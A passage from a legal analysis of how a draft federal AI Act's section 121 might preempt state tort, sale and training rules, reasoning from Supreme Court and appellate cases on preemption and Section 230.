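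Justice Thomas wrote for the four dissenters that the Court should look at what the suit would make the company do. On his reading, the smokers wanted to hold Philip Morris liable for what it had said about the health effects of smoking, which was the subject Congress had reserved for federal law. His approach has slightly more support now than in 2008, because the majority relied partly on the presumption against preemption that *Franklin* later set aside.

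*Morales* and *Altria* both concerned deceptive advertising and general consumer-protection statutes, but federal law preempted the state claims in *Morales* and not in *Altria*, mostly because the federal statutes were worded differently. A law against deception can easily "relate to" fares, but it is harder to call it "based on" smoking and health. Section 121 covers state laws "specifically regulating" model development. That is closer to the cigarette wording, because both concern what the state law is about and not merely what it affects. A state that sued a developer for falsely advertising how it had trained its model would rely on *Altria*.

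### Two rulings from 2026

The Supreme Court returned to general tort law twice in its 2025–26 term. In one case, John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and blamed it for his cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly approved the label without a cancer warning.

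In the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), Justice Kavanaugh wrote for seven justices that federal law displaced Durnell's claim. Both sides accepted that tort duties can be labelling requirements. Durnell mainly argued that the state and federal duties were the same, because Missouri law required only adequate warnings and the federal statute also requires them in general terms. Kavanaugh answered that this compared the duties at "far too high a level of generality". Missouri's duty, as the jury had applied it, required a cancer warning, while the EPA required the manufacturer to use a label without one.

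The ruling changed the outcome of many Roundup suits. The Ninth and Eleventh Circuits had allowed them, and Justice Jackson, dissenting with Justice Gorsuch, wrote that most other courts agreed with her. The ruling is also the Court's clearest recent instruction to judge a general duty by what it required of the defendant. But the federal statute limits the ruling's reach. Durnell lost because an agency had decided the question that the jury decided differently, and no federal agency decides what data a developer must filter.

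Six weeks earlier, ordinary negligence law had survived. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his vehicle, stopped at the side of an Illinois road. He sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that arranged the shipment, for hiring a trucking company with a poor federal safety rating. The federal trucking statute from *Pelkey* covers brokers too, but it preserves the states' authority to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles".

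In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), Justice Barrett wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the safety exception saved the suit. Everyone in the case agreed that states regulate safety partly through common-law duties. The Court read "with respect to" as "concerning", and reasoned that a duty to choose a trucking company carefully concerns trucks. It assumed, without deciding, that the main ban would otherwise have covered the claim.

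C.H. Robinson objected that the exception would then leave the ban with no effect. Barrett disagreed, because the ban would still stop states from regulating prices or routes for reasons unrelated to safety. The company also pointed out that a neighbouring provision on trips within a single state has a similar ban but no safety exception. Barrett admitted that she could not explain the difference but followed the text anyway, writing, "Better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute." Before this decision, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had blocked such suits, while the Sixth and Ninth had allowed them.

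In a separate opinion, Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, called the case closer than Barrett had suggested. He was persuaded partly because federal law imposes hardly any safety duties on brokers. If the statute also blocked state tort suits, brokers would operate in "a black hole with no meaningful safety-related regulation", and he doubted that Congress had intended this. A plaintiff suing a small AI developer could make the same point about section 121, because the draft Act's federal safety duties would not cover that developer.

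In both cases the justices described a general tort duty by the specific thing it required, which was a cancer warning in Durnell and a safer trucking company in Montgomery. This defeated Durnell because the statute in his case banned particular requirements, but it helped Montgomery because a savings clause protected laws about motor vehicles. Under section 121, a plaintiff would want the duty described in general terms, because the savings clause protects general laws.

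### Tort suits against AI companies

Courts have already begun to apply ordinary tort law to AI products. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. That October, she sued the app's maker, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* relied on negligence, product liability, wrongful death and Florida's general law on deceptive trade practices, and none was brought under an AI statute.

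In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Google remained in the case partly because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it made a component of the product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

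Most of Garcia's complaints concerned features of the released app, such as its lack of age checks. Section 121 would not affect a suit over those features because they belong to an AI system after release. But Garcia also blamed the underlying model's training data, and other plaintiffs have challenged other parts of development. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, alleged in a California suit that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to release it sooner. The draft Act counts such testing as part of development.

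### A verdict about training data

Suppose a company trains a model on text from the open web, including instructions for making a poison. It releases the model, a customer uses it to make the poison, and a victim sues the company for negligence. The judge asks the jury to say in writing what the company did wrong. The jury answers that a careful developer would have filtered the instructions out of the training data.

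Although the law in this case applies to everyone, the resulting duty applies only to people who train models, and they can comply only by training differently.

A developer would cite *Riegel* and *Durnell* to argue that courts should judge the law by that duty. Commentary on the draft Act also supports this approach. Bullock expects that a state law will probably be preempted if developers can realistically comply only by changing how they develop models, even if the law is presented as a rule on deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also identifies laws that require changes to training or testing before release as the difficult cases. The same reasoning extends to jury verdicts, although neither source was discussing them.

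The victim has a good answer in the ban's wording, which covers only a state "law or regulation". The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 uses nearly the same phrase, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). After Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and was killed by its propeller, her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a guard. The Court unanimously let the suit continue, partly because it read "law" and "regulation", used together, as referring to rules that legislatures and agencies enact and not to the common law.

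A developer could reply that the boat statute bans "a law or regulation", while section 121 uses the word "any". The difference has some weight because the Court in *Sprietsma* relied partly on the word "a", which suggested a single, discrete enactment. But the Court's other reason applies equally to section 121.

The word "specifically" helps the victim too. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock in Out of Control, doubts that a court would find that a law "specifically" regulates model development merely because compliance required changes to a model. It also points out that companies can often meet state rules by changing other parts of a product, such as output filters, account settings or human review. Many verdicts would leave that choice open. If the jury had found the company negligent without giving a reason, the company could respond with a better filter on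 the model's answers and leave its training data alone.

Even if the ban did cover the verdict, the draft Act's first savings provision would probably preserve it. The provision protects laws of general applicability and existing common-law remedies. A defendant could argue from *Durnell* that a duty to filter training data is not generally applicable. That argument would not affect the protection for common-law remedies, because a negligence suit is a common-law remedy whatever the jury finds about training. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that the draft preserves common-law remedies, "including product liability claims". *Montgomery* suggests that the Court would give the provision's wording its ordinary meaning, even if the result looked odd beside a ban on statutes that impose the same duty.

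The developer's best remaining argument is that it would be strange to let a jury require filtered training data when a legislature may not. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) summarises the provision as a promise not to "abridge or alter" common-law remedies, words the Supreme Court has read narrowly before. Congress used them in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, and in 1907 the Court held that they did not save a shipper's common-law claim that a railway's rate was unreasonable, because the statute "cannot be held to destroy itself". Congress used them again in aviation law, and Justice Scalia's opinion in *Morales* gave them little effect, calling the clause a relic of the years before deregulation.

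Neither precedent fits section 121 very well. The railway claim would have let courts set rates that Congress had assigned to a commission, and the aviation clause was older than the ban it was supposed to limit. Section 121's ban and savings provision were written together as parts of one bargain, so a judge would find it hard to dismiss the savings provision as a leftover from earlier law.

The savings provision is less clear about several related cases.

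- **New duties.** It is uncertain whether a duty to filter training data, which no court had recognised when the Act passed, would be part of an "existing" remedy. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte leaves the word "existing" out of its summary, and a plaintiff would say that negligence has always adapted to new machines. A developer would say that the old remedy is damages and the duty is new.
- **Tort law in statutes.** Some states have moved parts of their tort law into legislation. Ohio, for example, replaced its common-law product liability claims with a statute. A victim there could not rely on the words "common-law remedies" for such a claim and would have to show that the statute, as applied to training, was still general.
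- **Guidelines under general statutes.** Attorneys general could repeat the method of *Morales* by publishing detailed guidelines on training data and enforcing them through a consumer-protection statute. The statute is general and the guidelines are not. Because section 121 bans regulations as well as laws, a court could strike down formal rules of this kind and leave the statute standing.

Trahan's office lists consumer privacy among the general laws that the draft would keep. But Bullock and the writer of the reply to him both think the ban might well cover some regulations under California's privacy statute, including one for businesses that use personal information to train automated decision tools.

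A 2026 Senate bill handles some of these questions better. It would spare any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. That wording treats the whole body of common law as general, so a judge would have no reason to ask whether one verdict had become too specific. The National Law Review gives the same account of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

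Conflict preemption remains possible despite the savings provisions. A developer whose federally licensed auditor had approved its safeguards might compare that approval to the EPA's approval of Roundup's label. The comparison is weak because Monsanto was legally bound to use the approved label, whereas an auditor's approval does not forbid a developer from filtering its data more strictly. The developer would have to argue that federal policy deliberately left companies a choice of methods, as the regulators' standard did for carmakers in *Geier*. It might cite the draft's finding about state regulation of model development, but the savings provision in the same section weighs against that argument.

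Timing also favors the victim, because the ban could expire before a lawsuit ends. Durnell sued in 2019 and the Supreme Court ruled on his case in 2026, while section 121 would lapse three years after enactment. The draft does not specify what would happen after that date to a claim about a model trained while the ban was in force.

### The three rules

Whether the care rule survives would depend on the wording of the federal ban. Under the airline wording, a negligence claim about training would fail, because Scalia rejected a "loophole" for general laws. The device and pesticide wording would block the claim only if the verdict contradicted a requirement that a federal authority had imposed on that model. Under the cigarette wording, the claim would have a good chance of surviving, because the duty of care does not arise from anything to do with AI. Section 121 protects the rule better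 than any of these, because it uses the word "specifically" and preserves common-law remedies.

None of this helps the training rule, which applies to one activity. A state could not call it a common-law remedy, because a legislature wrote it. The sale rule binds many more people, but all of them sell AI, so it still singles out AI. The state would have to defend it as a rule on what happens after deployment.

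The training rule and the sale rule apply before anyone is hurt. A state left with only the care rule would lose that protection, because a negligence suit for damages requires an injury.

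## Rules on sale or use that force a change in how a product is made

Sometimes a company can obey a state law on selling a product only by changing how it makes the product. The sale rule could have this effect if a model fails the weapons test and only retraining would fix it. If Congress has reserved the making of the product for federal law and left its sale to the states, a court has to decide whether the state has regulated making or sale. The Supreme Court has answered differently in different cases, and as recently as the summer of 2026 two federal appeals courts interpreted the same statute in conflicting ways.

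### Pigs, fleet vehicles and gas pipes

In 2008 the Humane Society released an undercover video of workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and shocking cows that were too sick to walk. California responded by tightening its law. Slaughterhouses could no longer buy, receive or butcher animals that could not walk, or sell their meat, and had to kill such animals humanely at once. Violators faced up to a year in jail and a $20,000 fine.

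Federal rules were looser for pigs. An inspector could set aside a pig that could not walk, and the slaughterhouse could still sell the meat if it passed a second inspection. The Federal Meat Inspection Act also bars states from imposing requirements on a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations" that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. Pork producers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for them in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012).

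Most of the California law plainly regulated what happened inside the slaughterhouse. The ban on selling the meat was a harder question, because the federal government accepted that states could usually regulate a slaughterhouse's commercial sales. The Humane Society argued that the sales ban applied only after operations had ended, and at most gave slaughterhouses an incentive to remove the pigs earlier. Justice Kagan answered that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" to run their operations as the rest of the statute required. Otherwise, she reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way, which would "make a mockery" of the federal clause. Bullock relies on this passage to argue that states could not avoid section 121 by how they drafted their laws.

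Kagan's reasoning has limits, though. The sales ban the Court struck down enforced a set of direct rules on handling pigs. She also distinguished it from state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which two appeals courts had upheld. When a state bans horse slaughter, nobody delivers horses to the slaughterhouse. Pigs often become lame on the way there or after they arrive, so California was telling slaughterhouses what to do with animals already on their premises. The Court took no position on the horse cases, but it called this difference significant.

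In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), the Supreme Court considered six rules that the Los Angeles area's air pollution agency had adopted for operators of fleets such as buses, garbage trucks and airport shuttles. When operators added or replaced vehicles, four of the rules required them to choose vehicles that ran on alternative fuels, and the other two also allowed vehicles that met strict emission limits. The Clean Air Act forbids states and their agencies to adopt or enforce "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". The agency argued that a "standard" was a command to manufacturers, while its rules bound only buyers.

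Justice Scalia, writing for eight justices, rejected that argument. He reasoned that an emission standard describes the vehicle, and that a state can enforce it against the maker or the buyer. The manufacturer's right to sell an approved vehicle, he wrote, is "meaningless in the absence of a purchaser's right to buy" it. The Court held that at least some parts of the six rules were probably preempted and sent the case back. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit upheld the rules as they applied to purchases by state and local governments.

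Justice Souter dissented, partly because the rules excused operators when no compliant vehicle was on the market, so in his view they did not force anyone to build one. Scalia replied that once one manufacturer offered a compliant vehicle, the others would have to follow to keep their customers. He found it "quite bizarre" that a rule could be invalid until that moment and binding afterwards.

The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning to buildings in *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* (2023, amended in 2024). Berkeley had banned gas pipes beyond the meter in new buildings. The federal Energy Policy and Conservation Act bars state regulations "concerning the energy efficiency, energy use, or water use" of an appliance once a federal efficiency standard covers it. The trial judge dismissed the restaurants' suit because the ordinance did not regulate any appliance on its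 face.

Judge Bumatay, writing for the appeals court, thought this test was too narrow. He reasoned that a gas stove without a gas supply uses zero energy, and that zero is a quantity. He also read the word "concerning" to cover more than direct regulation, and noted that the statute lists building codes among the rules it can displace. Citing *National Meat* and *Engine Manufacturers*, he wrote that states "can't skirt the text of broad preemption provisions" by acting indirectly. That statement is about broad provisions, and "specifically regulating" is a narrower phrase than "concerning".

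### Peanuts, uranium and foie gras

In other cases, the courts did not treat pressure on a subject reserved to federal law as regulation of that subject. *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) involved the same ban on differing "requirements for labeling or packaging" of pesticides that later defeated John Durnell's claim. Twenty-nine Texas peanut farmers alleged that a Dow weedkiller had damaged their crops. Dow's label recommended the product wherever peanuts grow, but the farmers said it was harmful in alkaline soil like theirs. The Fifth Circuit ruled against them, reasoning that a verdict in their favor would induce Dow to change its label.

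Justice Stevens, writing for seven justices, rejected this "inducement" test. A requirement is a rule that a company must obey, and a jury verdict that "merely motivates an optional decision" is not one. The farmers could therefore sue over the product's design and over negligent testing, even if Dow then chose to rewrite the label. Claims that the label should have been different, such as the failure-to-warn claim Durnell lost, could survive only if they matched the federal duties.

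Stevens also considered bans on sales. The pesticide statute lets states regulate the "sale or use" of a pesticide, so a state could ban a product after finding that one of the uses approved on its label was unsafe. The manufacturer might well rewrite the label to get back on the market, but Stevens thought it would be wrong to call such a ban a labelling requirement. This is the closest Supreme Court support for the sale rule, because the statute, like section 121, reserved one subject to the federal government and expressly left sales to the states.

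In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine a large uranium deposit in Virginia challenged the state's ban on uranium mining. Under the Atomic Energy Act, federal regulators control the milling of uranium ore and the storage of the radioactive waste, but not mining on private land. Another provision leaves states free to regulate activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The company argued that Virginia had really banned mining because it feared radiation from milling and waste storage.

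The company lost by six votes to three. Justice Gorsuch, in a lead opinion that only two other justices joined, read the provision on purposes as preserving state powers and declined to search for the legislature's motive. He noted that legislators vote for many reasons and that courts might have to question them under oath to learn those reasons. Justice Ginsburg and two others agreed with the result but did not join his discussion of motive. She wrote, in a passage the Second Circuit later quoted, that federal regulation of some activities does not mean states "must authorize activities antecedent to those federally regulated". A developer therefore could not count on defeating the sale rule by citing speeches in which legislators said they wanted safer training. Under *Gade*, a second purpose does not save a law that directly regulates the reserved subject, so the state could not rely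 on its motives either.

The Ninth Circuit's foie gras decision, *Association des Éleveurs de Canards et d'Oies du Québec v. Becerra* (2017), came from the state that had lost *National Meat*. California banned the sale of products made by force-feeding a bird to enlarge its liver. The federal poultry statute bars states from adding to or changing its "ingredient requirements". Producers argued that California had in effect banned an ingredient, because foie gras is a force-fed liver. The court held that an ingredient is a physical component of the product, whereas force-feeding is something a farmer does to a living bird. Even a complete ban on foie gras would not have been an ingredient requirement, in the court's view. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019. (Whether a state may ban sales because of farming methods in other states is a separate question under the Commerce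 Clause.)

### The 2026 split over gas appliances

On 30 June 2026, in *Ass'n of Contracting Plumbers v. City of New York*, the Second Circuit rejected the Ninth Circuit's reading of the energy statute. New York City forbids burning high-carbon fuels in new buildings, which rules out gas stoves and boilers, and New York State has a similar law. Trade associations and unions argued, as the restaurants had in Berkeley, that these laws set the energy use of gas appliances to zero.

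Judge Pérez held that "energy use" in the statute is a technical term for a figure that manufacturers measure under standard test conditions before sale. That figure stays the same whether or not New Yorkers may install the appliance. She accepted that states cannot escape preemption by changing what their rules target. But she read federal law as displacing rules that use an appliance's "energy use" as their mechanism, and a rule does not meet that test merely by prohibiting an appliance. Inspectors could enforce the New York laws without knowing how much energy any stove consumes. She also noted that the broader reading could threaten the city's old fire-safety ban on indoor kerosene heaters.

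Two days later the Ninth Circuit itself narrowed *Berkeley* in *Rinnai America Corp. v. SCAQMD* (2026). The Los Angeles agency from *Engine Manufacturers* had adopted a rule that phases out the manufacture, sale and installation of certain gas water heaters and boilers that emit any nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The court upheld the rule by two votes to one. Judge Koh reasoned that the agency was carrying out its duties under the Clean Air Act, a situation *Berkeley* had not considered, and that the rule limited a heater's emissions rather than its energy use. The manufacturers accepted that ordinary emission limits were lawful, and Koh observed that the old limit of 20 parts per million had also kept some heaters off the market.

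Judge Lee argued in dissent that the rule had the same effect as Berkeley's ban on gas pipes, because no natural gas appliance can meet a limit of zero with current technology. The majority looked at what the rule required and left open how manufacturers would comply.

In August the Second Circuit refused to rehear *Association of Contracting Plumbers v. City of New York*, according to the Climate Litigation Database. In November the industry took its challenge to the city's ban to the Supreme Court, according to Cedar News' *Industry Brings Fight Over NYC Fossil Fuels Ban to Supreme Court* (2026). If the justices hear the case, they could settle how far a ban on using a product counts as a rule about the product's characteristics.

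### What separates the two groups of cases

The federal text explains most of these results, and the subjects Congress reserved for federal regulation matter as much as the words that trigger preemption. For example, two California laws banned the sale of meat because of how someone had treated the animal. The pig law failed because Congress had reserved the treatment of animals at slaughterhouses. The foie gras law survived because Congress had reserved ingredients, while California was regulating what happened on the farm.

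Section 121 reserves a process, the development of a model, so a state would do better to regulate what an AI service does than how its model was made. A law against selling models trained on weapons manuals would closely resemble the pig law, while a law against selling services that explain how to build weapons would not. *Engine Manufacturers* shows that a rule about a product's performance can fail too, but there Congress had reserved the performance standard itself. Section 121 reserves performance standards only in part, by treating safety evaluation before release as development.

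Courts give less weight than the commentary on section 121 does to whether a company has another way to comply. The lack of an alternative does not prove that a state has regulated the reserved subject. The mining company in *Virginia Uranium* had no lawful way to mine, and a landlord in New York has no lawful way to put a gas stove in a new building, but both laws survived. The engine makers won their challenge to the fleet rules even though the rules did not bind them and they could go on selling diesel trucks to other customers.

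A forced change in production can still be evidence that a sales rule regulates production. Kagan called the pork ban a command partly because its "inevitable effect" was that slaughterhouses would remove lame pigs from production. A state law is much harder to describe as a command about the reserved activity if a company can comply without changing that activity. Whether a company can do so would matter a good deal under section 121, because "regulating" a process suggests telling people how to carry it out.

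A state can also offer an incentive instead of issuing a command. The Court in *Engine Manufacturers* expressly left open whether the Clean Air Act displaced voluntary incentive programmes, and *Bates* treated even the threat of damages as something less than a requirement. The sale rule is a command because it bars everyone from offering an untested service. A state could soften it by giving companies that pass the test a defence in negligence suits, or by buying only tested services for its own agencies. The 2007 ruling on government fleets would help a state defend the purchasing policy. It is unclear how large a reward a state could offer before a judge treated it as a command. In *Engine Manufacturers* Scalia was willing to find that rules on buyers "effectively" compelled production, but those buyers had no choice.

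The last difference is what the federal statute preserves. The Clean Air Act forbids states to require "certification, inspection, or any other approval" relating to emissions before a vehicle's first retail sale. The sale rule would fail under that wording. By contrast, one of Section 121's savings provisions protects rules on offering a service. The meat statute preserves some state powers, but nothing in it protects state sales rules so directly.

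A savings clause for sales has limits. Federal pesticide law lets states regulate sales, but a state that banned the sale of a pesticide unless its label carried an extra warning would be regulating the label. Likewise, section 121 probably would not protect a state law that allowed the sale of AI services only if their developers had followed a prescribed training method.

### The sale rule when filters would pass the test

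Suppose the state tests the service as customers receive it. A company offers a chatbot whose underlying model can explain how to make a nerve agent. The company adds a filter that checks each question and answer and blocks the dangerous ones, and the chatbot passes the test. The company has not changed any of the model's learned parameters. In the draft Act's terms, the filter is part of the AI system, not the model.

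The state should win this case even under a functional test. As in *Bates*, the rule might motivate a company to retrain its model, but the company can comply in another way. A business that rents a model and cannot retrain it can still comply by adding a filter or switching suppliers. The rule also applies when someone offers a service, and the savings provision protects rules of that kind.

A developer would have two better arguments, the first about timing. The draft Act counts evaluation before deployment as development, so a state that requires a test before release is arguably regulating development, whatever the company does to pass. But section 121 doesn't say who must have access before a model counts as deployed, so the company might already have deployed the model by releasing it in another state or giving it to its own staff. A test done after that, but before the service goes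 on sale in the state, would arguably come after deployment. The state could strengthen its position by writing the rule to require the test after deployment and before sale, and by letting the seller or an outside laboratory test the finished service.

The other argument is that many filters are themselves AI models. Section 121 covers the development of "any" model, so a company that trained a new filter to pass the test would be developing a model because of a state law. But again, the rule does not require this. A company could license an existing filter, block certain topics with simple software or send risky requests to human reviewers. If a rule regulated development whenever a company responded by training a model, the ban would reach state fraud and privacy laws, since companies train models to comply with those too.

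The state could also benefit if a developer sued before the rule took effect and asked a judge to block it entirely. Such a suit is called a facial challenge. Unlike the facial test, the term refers to how much of a law the plaintiff attacks. The manufacturers in *Rinnai* brought a facial challenge, and the majority gave this as a separate reason for ruling against them. The agency's rule also covered a type of heater that had no federal standard, so the manufacturers could not show that the rule was invalid in every application. A developer challenging the whole sale rule would have the same difficulty if some services could comply by using a filter. Lee objected that this lets a state rescue an invalid law by including one valid provision. A developer could avoid the problem by challenging the rule only as it applied to its own model.

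### The sale rule when only retraining would pass

The sale rule as written is riskier for the state because it requires the service's model to have passed the test. If "model" has the same meaning as in the draft Act, the state would test the learned parameters with every filter switched off. A company whose model failed would have to change those parameters, which counts as development, or use a different model.

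*National Meat* would then be the developer's best precedent. The state would argue that its rule takes effect only when someone offers a service, after development has ended. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the same argument when the Humane Society made it about pork. The developer would add, as Wilkinson did about email, that the strictest state's rule would become the national one.

The state could argue that its rule stands alone, while California's sales ban enforced direct rules on handling pigs. It could compare a model that fails the test to horse meat, a product the state does not allow on its market, and add that the developer remains free to train the model as it likes and sell it elsewhere. It could also cite Stevens's example of the unsafe pesticide. These arguments are reasonable, and the savings provision makes them stronger than they were in *National Meat*. But a test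 of the bare model measures the direct product of training and leaves out any safeguards a seller might add later. A judge using a functional test would probably find that this version specifically regulates development. The state would have a better chance under a facial test, though the rule's reference to a model test would still count against it.

A harder case arises if the state tests the finished service and filters are too weak to pass, either because users find ways around them or because the state sets a pass mark that no filter can meet. The text of the rule would let companies choose their methods, but in practice only retraining would work. Lee's approach in *Rinnai* would favour the developer, while Koh's would favour the state.

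Koh's approach fits section 121 better. "Specifically regulating" describes what the state law does, and a rule that allows any method does not become a rule about training just because the other methods have failed. Lee's approach would also make the rule's validity depend on engineering. The rule could be lawful while filters worked, preempted after hackers learned to defeat them, and lawful again once someone built a better filter. Scalia objected to a similar on-and-off result in *Engine Manufacturers*, although his objection there counted against the state. A developer would have a stronger case if it could show that the legislature knew from the start that no filter could pass, because the open choice of methods would then be a pretence.

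Whether a sale rule forces a company to change how it trains a model can also depend on how the company distributes it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter. Some developers instead publish the learned parameters for anyone to download, and a person who downloads the model can leave the filter out. If the state extended the sale rule to downloads, the developer could comply only by training the model differently or by not offering it in the state. A court could therefore uphold the rule against a chatbot company but strike it down against a developer that publishes its models. A judge could do this by blocking the rule only for downloads, much as the Ninth Circuit in *Berkeley* left the city free to enforce its ordinance against appliances that federal law did not cover.

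## Section 230 and the duty a law imposes

Courts have had the most practice deciding what a state law requires of an internet company in cases under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the federal statute that protects websites and apps from liability for what their users post. Its main clause bars treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider." A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a website that helps create unlawful material loses the protection for that material. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling that exposed the online service Prodigy to liability for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy had tried to moderate its message boards.

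Section 230 lets states enforce any law that is consistent with it, but bars claims and liability under "any State or local law that is inconsistent with this section". This clause has no trigger words that name a subject and no exemption for laws of general applicability, so it makes no difference whether a state law mentions the internet. (Section 230 does leave some other bodies of law alone, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law.) Defamation law is centuries older than the internet and also applies to newspapers and neighbours, yet section 230 bars defamation claims that seek to hold a website liable for a user's post. Some laws written only for websites survive.

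The leading early case is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the post, was getting an abusive call about every two minutes within days. AOL took down the first post, but others followed, and he sued the company for negligence because it had been slow to remove them and had not screened for new ones.

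Judge Wilkinson, who later wrote the *Omega* decision on email, held for the Fourth Circuit that section 230 barred the suit. Zeran called his claim negligence, but he wanted to hold AOL liable for deciding what to publish and what to withdraw, which is a publisher's job. Wilkinson also rejected the argument that AOL became liable once it knew about the posts, because he feared that a service liable on notice would delete whatever anyone complained about. Justice Thomas criticised this part of the ruling in a 2020 statement. He pointed out that Congress mentioned only publishers and speakers, while the common law treated distributors, such as booksellers, separately and held them liable for defamation they knew about. Most courts still follow *Zeran*.

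### The duty test in two steps

The Ninth Circuit turned this reasoning into a test in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her, with nude photographs and her work contact details, and strangers came to her office expecting sex. She asked Yahoo several times to remove the profiles. A Yahoo executive then called her and promised to take the matter personally to the team that could stop the profiles. Nothing happened for about two months, until she sued.

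Barnes claimed that Yahoo had taken on the job of removing the profiles and done it carelessly, and that it had broken a promise she relied on. Judge O'Scannlain wrote that the name of a claim does not matter. A court must ask whether the duty in dispute "derives from the defendant's status or conduct" as a publisher or speaker. Removing a post is something publishers do, so section 230 barred the claim of carelessness. Yahoo's duty to keep its promise came from the promise itself, so that claim could continue. The Supreme Court had made a similar distinction in *Wolens*, the frequent-flyer case.

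In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit set out the test in two steps. Facebook users who had lost money to fraudulent advertisers sued Meta for failing to keep scammers off the site.

1. The judge asks where the duty comes from. If the defendant owes it because it publishes other people's material, section 230 bars the claim. A duty that comes from a contract, or from making a product, passes this step.
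2. The judge asks what the duty requires the defendant to do. If the company could avoid liability only by monitoring what others post, section 230 bars the claim even though the duty came from somewhere else.

Meta's users could proceed with their claim that the company had promised in its terms of service to act against scams, but their negligence claim failed.

The first step alone would be easy to evade, because a plaintiff can describe almost any complaint about a post as a complaint about a carelessly built website. The second step is a functional test that looks at what the law would require a company to do. A law that openly names websites can still pass both steps if obeying it does not involve policing what users say.

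### A housing site, a rental rule and a speed filter

Section 230 protects a company only for information that comes from someone else. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. Before anyone could use the site, it made them state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and say what they wanted in a housemate. Two fair-housing groups sued under federal and California laws against housing discrimination, which apply to landlords whether or not they advertise online.

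In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit ruled by eight votes to three that section 230 did not cover the questions, because the company had written them. Nor did it cover the answers that users had to pick from a menu, or the search system that sorted people by those answers. Judge Kozinski reasoned that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site also had a blank box for additional comments, where some users wrote discriminatory things without prompting, and section 230 did protect the company for those. (Roommates.com won in the end. In 2012 the same court held that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a housemate.)

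Santa Monica, California, banned most short-term home rentals unless the host stayed in the home and held a city licence. It then required booking platforms to collect hotel taxes and give the city information about listings and bookings, and barred them from completing a booking, or taking a fee for one, if the home was not on the city's registry. HomeAway and Airbnb sued, arguing that nobody wants to browse homes that cannot be booked, so the booking rule would in practice force them to check users' listings and delete the illegal ones.

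The Ninth Circuit upheld the ordinance in *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019). The ordinance required the platforms to check each booking request against a registry, and Judge Nguyen noted that such requests are internal records that the public never sees. She accepted that removing the listings might well be the best business decision, but the ordinance did not require it. She compared the platforms to businesses with physical premises, which also have to follow local rules on tax, employment and zoning.

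A facial test would have treated this ordinance as a law about websites because it put duties only on "hosting platforms", but the duty test did not. AI developers would make an argument about the sale rule similar to the platforms' argument about practical effect. The court rejected the platforms' argument because they could comply another way, even if it was commercially unattractive.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) applied the test to a product's design. Snapchat, a messaging app, let users overlay their current speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour and hit a tree. One of them had opened the speed filter shortly before the crash. The parents of two of them sued Snap for negligent design, alleging that many young users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100.

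Section 230 did not bar the suit. The claim passed the first step because every manufacturer owes a duty to design a reasonably safe product, a duty unrelated to publishing. It passed the second because Snap could have removed the filter without altering any user's messages. The court added that the parents could not have held Snap liable for showing the boys other people's videos of speeding.

### Where the courts divide

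*Lemmon* encouraged many more suits over app design, and their results depend heavily on how a judge describes the duty. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a 15-year-old boy signed up for a dating app for gay men by claiming to be an adult, and four men he met through it sexually assaulted him. He argued that the app was defective because it matched children with adults. The Ninth Circuit accepted that he was relying on a general duty to make safe products, but held that Grindr could satisfy it only by monitoring its users' profiles and messages, so section 230 barred the claim.

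Later that year, the same court was more favorable to the plaintiffs in *Doe v. Twitter*. Criminals had coerced two 13-year-old boys into making sexual videos, which then spread on Twitter. The court threw out most of the boys' claims. But a federal statute requires companies that know of such material to report it to a national clearinghouse, and the court let a claim based on that duty proceed because reporting a video is different from deciding whether to publish it. A claim that Twitter had made it too hard for victims to report videos also survived.

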